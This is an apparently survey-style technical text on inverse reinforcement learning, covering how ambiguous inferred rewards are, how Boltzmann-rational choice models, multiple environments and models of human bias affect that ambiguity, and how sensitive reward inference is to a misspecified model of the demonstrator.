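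**Potential shaping.** Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything except the first potential cancels. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. Adding a constant c is the special case where Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

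**Lowering the reward of actions the demonstrator never takes** doesn't change the value of the demonstrator's policy and can't raise the value of any other, so that policy remains optimal. This is possible only if the reward depends on the action.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change that preserves the set of optimal policies. A new reward r has the same optimal actions as the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

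r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others. This is the formula for the feasible reward set again, with Ψ as the value function. The only difference is that the penalties for avoided actions must be strictly positive, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that is optimal. If she never visits some states, even more rewards fit.

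### When the agent may leave

The two-state example contains almost no ambiguity if rewards that differ only by scaling and shifting count as the same. A state-only reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour there if B is worth at least as much as A, and all such rewards except the constant ones are scaled and shifted versions of (0, 1). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a state-only reward by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the optimal policies in any environment with the same states. They regard the resulting rewards as one reward in different units.

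The SVM can't choose between (0, 2.5) and (−2.5, 0), yet if the agent may leave for a permanent state worth 0, she should stay under the first reward and leave under the second, as before. Amin and Singh's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the exit adds a third state and the shift of −2.5 applies only to the first two. If we also subtract 2.5 from the exit state, leaving from A is worth −5 and staying is worth −3, so she should stay under both rewards.

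A demonstrator who could never leave A and B has given no evidence about how they compare with anything outside them. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where a run ends and no more reward follows.

### Why a learned reward can fail in a new environment

A learned reward can fail after a small change as well as a large one like adding an exit. Suppose a commuter doesn't mind queues, so her reward is 1 at the office and 0 elsewhere. We can apply potential shaping to this reward, with a potential of −2 at the office and 0 elsewhere, and average the result over the possible next states.

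| | Her own reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the motorway | 0 | −1.44 |
| Taking the back streets | 0 | −0.90 |
| Each step in the queue | 0 | −0.90 |
| Each step at the office | 1 | 1.20 |

In the original environment, the motorway beats the back streets by 0.27 under both her own reward and the shaped reward. When the council removes the traffic lights and the back streets succeed with probability 0.6, the motorway is still better by 0.15 under her own reward, but the back streets are better by 0.03 under the shaped reward. This happens because the table still contains a shaping term of −0.90 for the back streets, which was right for the old probabilities but should now be −1.08.

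A reward that also depends on the next state would adjust automatically, because each step's shaping term depends only on where the step begins and ends. But this form of reward has its own ambiguity. Suppose the observer adds a bonus of 1 for each motorway trip that reaches the office and a penalty of 4 for each one that ends in the queue. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these cancel on average, so the commuter's behaviour doesn't rule them out. If the chance of a queue falls to 0.1, they add an average of 0.5 per trip, and a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 40 would add 5.

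Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the transition probabilities for a state and action change, then for any number we choose, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and gives that state and action that number as its average reward in the new one. They note that the result is this strong only because the reward may depend on the next state.

### What choice frequencies add

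Someone who always takes the better action behaves the same way whether it is slightly better or far better. A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse action can reveal more about the size of the difference, if she makes mistakes less often when the difference is larger.

The Boltzmann-rational model makes this precise:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and the temperature τ measures how random her choices are. Taking logarithms gives

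τ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The observer can therefore work out how much better one action is than another from how often she chooses each. In the original version of the model, Q is calculated as if she will act optimally after this step. Most of the theory uses a version in which Q accounts for her future randomness and she gets a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to τ times the entropy of her choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two versions leave the same things undetermined.

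In the two-state example, the actions' Q values differ by 0.2 times the difference between the rewards of B and A. The table shows how often the demonstrator takes action 1.

| Rewards of A and B | Perfectly optimal | Boltzmann-rational, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 100% | 62% |
| (−2.5, 0) | 100% | 62% |
| (0, 5) | 100% | 73% |
| (0, 25) | 100% | 99.3% |

Choice frequencies determine the difference between the two rewards, but can't distinguish (0, 2.5) from (−2.5, 0). They determine the scale of the rewards only relative to the temperature, since (0, 5) with τ = 2 gives the same frequencies as (0, 2.5) with τ = 1.

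With a perfectly optimal demonstrator, one observation of each state is enough to learn the policy, and further observations add nothing. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, further observations keep adding precision. Estimating the difference between B and A with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 1,700 observed choices if the rewards are (0, 2.5), and about 60,000 if they are (0, 25), because the demonstrator then rarely takes action 2.

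All this depends on assuming an exact form for the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, and that assumption is questionable for people. Economists usually explain the same choice frequencies differently. Rawat and Rust describe models in which the agent always chooses the best action but knows something the observer doesn't, such as how she feels about each option that day. Kang proves that the two models predict identical behaviour if these unseen influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. We therefore can't tell from the data whether her choices vary because she makes mistakes or because she has reasons we can't see.

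### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues determined exactly which rewards fit a Boltzmann-rational policy of the second kind. For such an agent, the value of a state is V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so the formula for her choices becomes τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

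The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Their theorem states that V can be any function, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal.

To check this, we can define r using any function v in place of V. The immediate reward plus the discounted average of v is then τ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for the value of a state gives v(s) + τ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation for the value function, and since that equation has only one solution, v is the value function for r.

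Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one per state, which are exactly the ones that potential shaping describes. A perfectly optimal demonstrator also leaves the penalty for each avoided action undetermined, whereas a Boltzmann-rational one fixes it at −τ log π(a | s).

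Economists had found the same result earlier. Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines used the same model of choice, and Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that rewards which produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. As Kang explains, economists resolve this by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in each state. In the bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine. The anchor's choice probabilities then determine V, and V determines all the other rewards.

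The choice of anchor can greatly affect predictions of behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the true rewards of states A and B are 0 and 2.5, and the observer assumes that action 2 always earns 0. Seeing her take action 1 62% of the time and action 2 38% of the time, he concludes that action 1 earns 0.5 in both states and that she doesn't care which state she is in. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly. But if the two actions swapped their effects, she would take action 1 only 38% of the time, and he would still predict 62%. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is right only for fitting her behaviour in the old environment.

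Some questions can be answered without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses log π(a | s) as a reward, which amounts to setting V to zero. This reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, because shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. It also predicts how the agent would behave if some actions were no longer available, for example after a platform removed an option. Both results require the transition probabilities and the discount factor to stay the same.

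Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also remove the ambiguity, if the actions are varied enough. Shaping would then have to change the reward of every action in a state by the same amount, so the average potential of the next state couldn't depend on the action. In the two-state example this forces Φ to be constant, so the frequencies determine the reward up to an added constant. The commuter's reward remains ambiguous because she has only one real choice, and its frequency gives one equation for two unknown differences between the rewards of the junction, the queue and the office.

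Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from a learner's, is also designed to separate the reward from the potential. Kang shows that if transitions are deterministic and training reaches its exact optimum, the classifier learns the log of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. Splitting these log probabilities into a reward and a potential also requires that the reward dep ​end only on the state and that the states be well enough connected.

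### Which data are good enough for which use?

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to compare sources of data, including people's judgements about which of two runs is better, assuming unlimited data from each source.

| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Scale, potential shaping and the size of each avoided action's disadvantage |
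| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and how the reward for a step varies with the next state |
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Nothing about steps that can occur |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Always the scale, and sometimes everything except the order and signs of the rewards |

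(The sources that use complete runs also leave open the reward for any step that no run can reach.)

Comparing fragments reveals so much because a fragment can be a single step. Comparing one step with no steps at all shows whether that step's reward is positive and, if the noise follows the Boltzmann form, how large it is. As with behaviour, noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of errors shows how close the two fragments are in total reward.

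If we only want an optimal policy for the same environment, every source in the table is good enough except error-free comparisons. If we know only that the commuter prefers the office to the junction and the junction to the queue, we can't tell whether she would accept a 20% risk of a queue. To choose well when outcomes are uncertain, we also need to know how strong her preferences are.

Learning a reward function that transfers to a new environment is much harder. Skalse and colleagues find that any source whose data could be computed from the Q function is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer, at least if rewards may depend on the next state. Combining two sources helps if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most sources have similar ambiguities in a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

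### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh study an experimenter who can place a demonstrator in any environment with a given set of states. The demonstrator acts optimally, and her reward depends only on the state. They prove that a logarithmic number of environments is enough to find the reward, up to scaling and an added constant.

A simple scheme shows why so few environments can be enough. In the first, she can move from any state to any other or stay where she is, so she goes to her favourite state and remains there. In the second, each action excludes a different state and leads to all the others with equal probability, so she picks the action that excludes her least favourite. We can call these states' rewards 1 and 0. In each later environment, from every other state, she can either stay there for good or take a gamble that puts her permanently in her favourite state with probability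 p and in her least favourite otherwise. She stays if the state's reward is above p. Setting each state's p to the middle of the remaining range for its reward halves the uncertainty about every state at once, so seven of these later environments find every reward to within 1/128, however many states there are.

Few experimenters have this much control. They cannot, for example, make a commuter queue for ever. Amin and Singh also show that when an experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is nearly the best strategy. Even so, no series of experiments can rule out that the demonstrator is indifferent to everything and acted as she did by chance.

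In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. She demonstrates what she wanted only when the machine surprises her by doing worse than she would have done. The aim is to limit the number of surprises, so ambiguity about her reward function matters only when it leads to one.

### Watching the same reward under different conditions

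With Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, without any experimental control. The formula of Cao and colleagues expresses the reward in terms of a different unknown value function for each environment, but the reward must be the same in both. Setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if these equations have no solutions beyond the unavoidable constant ones.

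*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with one block row, [I − γT_a, I − γ′T′_a], for each action a, where T_a and T′_a are the action's transition matrices in the two environments. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

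The commuter's world fails this test. If we observe her before and after the council removes the traffic lights, the rank is 4, but the test requires 5. The change shows how much she prefers being at the office to starting again at the junction. But the motorway leads to a queue 20% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell a dislike of queues from a dislike of motorway driving. We need a third environment, such as one where roadworks make queues more likely.

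Observing the demonstrator under a second discount factor can resolve the ambiguity, just as observing them in a second environment can. In the two-state example, the observer couldn't tell whether the demonstrator liked state B or simply liked action 1, because with γ = 0.5 both explanations predicted that the demonstrator would choose action 1 62% of the time. With γ = 0.9, a preference for B predicts 71%, while a liking for action 1 still predicts 62%. About 120 observed choices are enough to make this difference twice its standard error. If the second discount factor were 0.51, the predictions would hardly differ, and the observer would need about 170,000 choices. So a problem can pass the rank test and still require too many observations to be practical. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to error as well as whether they have a unique solution.

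A deadline can also help identify the reward, provided that the reward is the same at every step and the observer knows the final state's value. At the last decision, the future no longer matters, so a demonstrator who only cares about being in B takes each action half the time, while one who likes action 1 still takes it 62% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour with such a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator could be in any state at the last decision and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of state visits.

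All these remedies assume that the demonstrators share one reward and that the observer knows their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues prove that even under these assumptions, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward if the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. A commuter may love sunshine, but her choices don't show it because she can't affect the weather.

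A reward doesn't have to be fully determined to be useful in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned in two environments give optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with 400 states where wind pushes the agent. Four demonstrators, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to train an agent for any other distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous.

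Their other example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The test gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed, but the learned reward still transferred to a much more volatile environment. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the data determined it exactly.

In practice the observer has to estimate the transition matrices, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank test with a stricter one, which requires the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. This singular value measures how far the matrix is from having rank below 2n − 1. Making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many observations.

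### How fast does the remaining error shrink?

Recent work on Boltzmann-rational demonstrators gives sharper rates for the statistical error, but only by assuming there is no ambiguity or by choosing a question that the ambiguity doesn't affect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every change in the weights of a reward's known features would change behaviour. Under this assumption, they show that the squared error in the weights shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. If the model is right and transitions are deterministic, this error is of order τd/n for d features, up to logarithmic factors.

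Their measure counts errors only as far as they affect behaviour, so an error that barely changes the demonstrator's choices counts for little, even if it would matter a great deal in another environment. The result also applies only once n passes a threshold, which is higher when some change in the weights has very little effect on behaviour.

The learned reward predicts whole trajectories less well than the best reward of this form, and this gap also shrinks as 1/n. Earlier bounds on this kind of loss shrank only as 1/√n. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 now takes 100 times as much data, instead of 10,000 times as much. With random transitions the error can be larger, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is then both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

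Van der Laan and colleagues instead estimate quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. With n observations, their estimator has an error of order 1/√n. In large samples, this error is approximately normal, with the smallest variance any regular method can achieve. They can therefore construct valid confidence intervals without assuming a simple formula for the reward.

The intervals require a known discount factor and a demonstrator who takes every action with at least some minimum probability. The method also uses estimates of the policy and the transition probabilities, which can come from flexible machine learning. Errors in these estimates affect the result only through their squares and products, so they roughly need to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). If the observer adds an anchor to estimate the reward itself, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that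 the anchor is wrong. In the two-state example, the observer could get a very narrow interval around 0.5 for the demonstrator's liking of action 1, even though the demonstrator has no such liking.

In a game, the observer can sometimes create the variation he needs by changing his own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader, such as a ranger patrol, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, such as a poacher, who responds Boltzmann-rationally. They prove that in some games, a leader who never varies his strategy can't reliably get his loss below a fixed level, however many responses he sees. If he chooses strategies to learn about the follower's reward, his loss after K rounds is of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in that reward. No method can make the loss fall faster than 1/√K in every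 game.

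## What if the demonstrator is not optimal?

Most of the results so far assume a demonstrator who chooses well, or whose mistakes follow a known formula. Rawat and Rust describe economics and inverse reinforcement learning as both inferring preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions lead to. But people misjudge risks, give in to temptation and underestimate how long things take. These errors tend to go in the same direction, so more data won't average them out.

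### How a mistake affects the SVM

In the two-state example, a demonstrator who prefers state B should always take action 1. Suppose she does so in A but mistakenly takes action 2 in B. Her two choices put opposite constraints on the reward. As we saw earlier, only constant rewards satisfy both, so Komanduru and Honorio's SVM, which excludes constant rewards, has no solution. A soft margin doesn't help, because any reward that reduces the slack in one constraint increases the slack in the other by at least as much. The solution is then the zero reward, however heavily the program penalises violations, so one mistake cancels all the evidence from the other state.

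At least the observer can see that something is wrong. If the reward could depend on the action, he would see no sign of it, because every deterministic policy would then be optimal for some reward.

Other mistakes satisfy all the constraints. Suppose a second commuter's reward for a queue is −2, but she believes that the motorway leads to a queue only 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Taking the motorway is optimal given her belief. With the true figure, her habit is worth 8.02, while always taking the back streets would be worth 8.18.

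She behaves exactly like the first commuter, so the SVM returns the same reward for both. An observer who knows that the office is worth 1 and the junction 0 concludes that her queue reward is at least −1.5, which excludes the true value. More data would only make him more confident in this limit. If he knew what she believed, he could replace the real probabilities in the constraint vectors with hers. The limit would then be −9, which is correct but much looser.

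### One policy, many explanations

The observer can't learn her beliefs from the same behaviour that he is using to learn her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner returns the observed policy when given that reward.

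Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. So if we assume nothing about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

The table gives five explanations of the second commuter's habit.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| −2 for the queue, 1 for the office | Plans well, but underestimates the risk of a queue |
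| 2 for the queue, −1 for the office | Makes the same plans as above, by first reversing the sign of the reward |
| 1 for taking the motorway, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for taking the motorway, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 everywhere | Takes the motorway whatever the reward is |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. The first of these describes a fully rational agent who gets exactly what she wants at every step, and the second an agent who minimises the opposite reward.

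Observing an optimal demonstrator in many environments can remove much of the ambiguity about her reward. It doesn't remove the ambiguity between these explanations, because each can fit her behaviour in any number of environments. For example, the planner that ignores the reward can return whatever she does in each one.

A machine that acts on her behalf can't guard against high regret by choosing a cautious policy either. Regret is the difference between the best achievable value and the value of the policy the machine follows. Let M be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward that fits her behaviour, and let R be a reward under which some policy has that regret. M is then the difference between the best and worst achievable values under R. For any policy π, the regret under R is the best value minus the value of π. Under −R, which also fits her behaviour, the regret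 is the value of π minus the worst value, because reversing the reward turns the worst policy into the best. These two regrets add up to M, so whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least M/2 under one of the two rewards.

### Does simplicity favour the right explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, even though in most of science we would use it to reject an explanation that seems so contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

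Any compatible pair contains a program for the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A few more lines turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 otherwise, with a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

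These results hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the constant is small. Even a small constant could matter if each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, since 20 bits would change the probability by a factor of about a million. The results therefore don't prove that a degenerate pair is more probable than the intended one.

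That stronger claim depends on a conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest. The argument is that a realistic planner must specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it must specify that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The policy also doesn't determine which actions count as biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't need it, because the reversed pair is about as short as the intended one.

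### Can extra assumptions narrow the choice?

Assuming that people do fairly well by their own standards rules out the agent who minimises her reward, but it favours the other two degenerate pairs over the intended explanation of the second commuter's habit. The fully rational agent and the agent with a reward of zero both have no regret, while under the intended explanation the commuter has a regret of 0.16. For the assumption to help, the observer also has to restrict the reward, for example by letting it depend only on the agent's location.

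Other proposals change the measure of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs need little more time than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but one can build new ones that meet this requirement by using one standard pair in half of the states and a different one in the rest.

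The most promising reply is that we know a lot about human psychology. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A machine with the same assumptions could rule out most of the pairs.

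The assumptions have to be right, however. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

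Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and thinks, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human Alice, we would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

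The theorem therefore shows that learning what people want requires some information besides the policy, not that it is impossible.

### Which wrong models are harmless?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how accurate the observer's model must be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer who has unlimited data but is wrong about how the demonstrator plans. The observer infers a reward that would produce the demonstrator's behaviour if his model were right. Skalse and Abate call the model robust to this error if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's true reward.

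The assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to any error by the demonstrator. The observer takes the set of actions she uses to be the set of optimal actions, so he is wrong if the two sets differ.

The Boltzmann-rational model is robust for a much wider range of demonstrators, exactly those who take every action at least occasionally and take the best actions most often. Suppose a demonstrator makes a mistake 10% of the time, whether the stakes are high or low. The Boltzmann model is wrong about her, so an observer who uses it will misjudge how much each choice matters to her, but he will still identify the best action in each state.

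If the observer also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, a Boltzmann model of the demonstrator can be wrong only about the temperature. Similarly, a maximum-entropy model can be wrong only about the weight it gives to randomness.

The condition that the demonstrator takes the best action most often distinguishes noise from bias. The second commuter fails it because she takes the worse action more often, and so do people who regularly start their work too late. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to many kinds of random error, but not to the systematic errors that psychologists have documented for decades.

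### The discount factor and the transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result about transition probabilities to any policy that can be computed from the optimal Q function. The discount factor is especially worrying because researchers often choose it for convenience, and estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

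To see what can go wrong, suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.91 and takes action 1 62% of the time in both states. The observer assumes 0.9. As before, he can choose any value function V, and the reward

log π(a | s) + V(s) − 0.9 Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

will fit her behaviour. Let V be 0 in state A and −200 in state B. For a discount factor of 0.91, the last term should have been multiplied by 0.91 instead of 0.9. The error adds −1.6 to the reward for action 1 and −0.8 to the reward for action 2. Action 1 had an advantage of only 0.5, so an agent that plans with this reward and the true discount factor will prefer action 2.

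Such a reward exists however close the two discount factors are, but it has to be more extreme the closer they are. In this example the rewards range from −129 to 144, although the demonstrator's preference for action 1 is worth only 0.5. If the observer's discount factor were wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.01, V would have to be below −1,250 in state B. An observer with good reason to exclude such large rewards is much safer than the theorem suggests. (He could also set V to zero and return log π(a | s), which doesn't require a discount factor. But that reward only restates how often she takes each action.)

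In their first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with nearly the right policies. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way to 1 for rewards that rank them in the opposite order. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale both rewards to the same size and take half the Euclidean distance between them. They prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, at which point they describe the two rewards as nearly unrelated.

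They prove a similar result about small errors in the observed policy. A model is robust to such errors only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this property. For example, in the two-state example with a temperature of 1, the demonstrator takes action 1 50.05% of the time under the reward (0, 0.01) and 49.95% of the time under (0.01, 0). These policies are almost the same, although the rewards are exact opposites, at a distance of 1.

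The distance ignores the size of a reward, so it treats this as the worst possible error, even though a demonstrator with either reward hardly cares what happens. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that errors are usually large.

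### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, though it begins with a negative result. If actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any model of the demonstrator, there is another model that makes almost the same predictions but leads to a very different inferred reward.

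The alternative model differs from the original only at the observed actions. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees a single choice. The alternative model makes numbers extremely close to that choice a billion times more likely, but only if the demonstrator has one particular kind of reward. If this range is narrow enough, the model's overall predictions hardly change, but the observed choice now looks like overwhelming evidence for that kind of reward. Hong and colleagues point out that no real bias would single out the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

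They then assume that the reward has a list of unknown parameters θ, that the data would determine these under the right model, and that both models are strongly log-concave. The last condition roughly means that an action which becomes less attractive as a parameter increases can't become attractive again as the parameter increases further. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

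(2/c) × the average divergence between the real and assumed policies,

where c measures how strongly log-concave the models are, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

For a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor, the divergence is in turn at most

2k R_max |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)),

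where k is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ and γ* the assumed and actual discount factors. A similar bound holds for false beliefs about the transition probabilities. These bounds do shrink to zero with the error, but they can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula gives about 9. A model that predicts a completely random choice among five actions is never further than log 5, or about 1.6, from any demonstrator.

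The experiments give better evidence that ordinary biases do limited harm. In three grid worlds, the agent could stop at a safe waypoint or go on past lava to a more valuable goal, and its moves went astray 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated this risk or were too short-sighted, and inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they inferred the position of the pad. In every case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

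To test this with real people, they recorded ten players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy.

Each of these experiments infers a single number, so the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results hardly arises. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections limit how far the optimistic result applies, but they don't refute it. A roughly correct model can be enough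 when the observer knows the form of the reward and has only a few numbers to fill in, but not when almost any reward is possible.

Even in small problems, ignoring a demonstrator's bias can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator in random MDPs and a driving task. If the observer knew which kind he was watching, irrationality sometimes helped him, because it made her behaviour more informative about the reward. If he assumed she was Boltzmann-rational, the loss in accuracy was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one grid world, a demonstrator who could see at most four steps ahead went to the nearest reward because she didn't know about a better one further away, and the observer concluded that the nearest reward must be nearly as good as the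 further one.

### Learning the biases from data

If we can't list people's biases in advance, we might learn them together with the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that acts as the planner, assuming that a demonstrator has the same biases in all similar tasks. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they needed a further assumption and tried two. The first was that the demonstrator's reward is known in some of the tasks, which they used to train the network. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

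Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and for the first method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards.

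The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network, learning the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network, learning both, starting near optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% |
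| Network, learning both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect the result in the fifth row. Without known rewards or a starting point near optimality, learning the reward and how the demonstrator plans at the same time was almost useless.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighs the gain. Their evidence is the exact planner's score of 98.1% in the last row, which is for an optimal demonstrator. The exact planner also scored between 87% and 99% for the biased demonstrators without noise. But it scored only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and both learning methods clearly beat it over all 12 demonstrators. So the conclusion depends on which demonstrators one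 expects.

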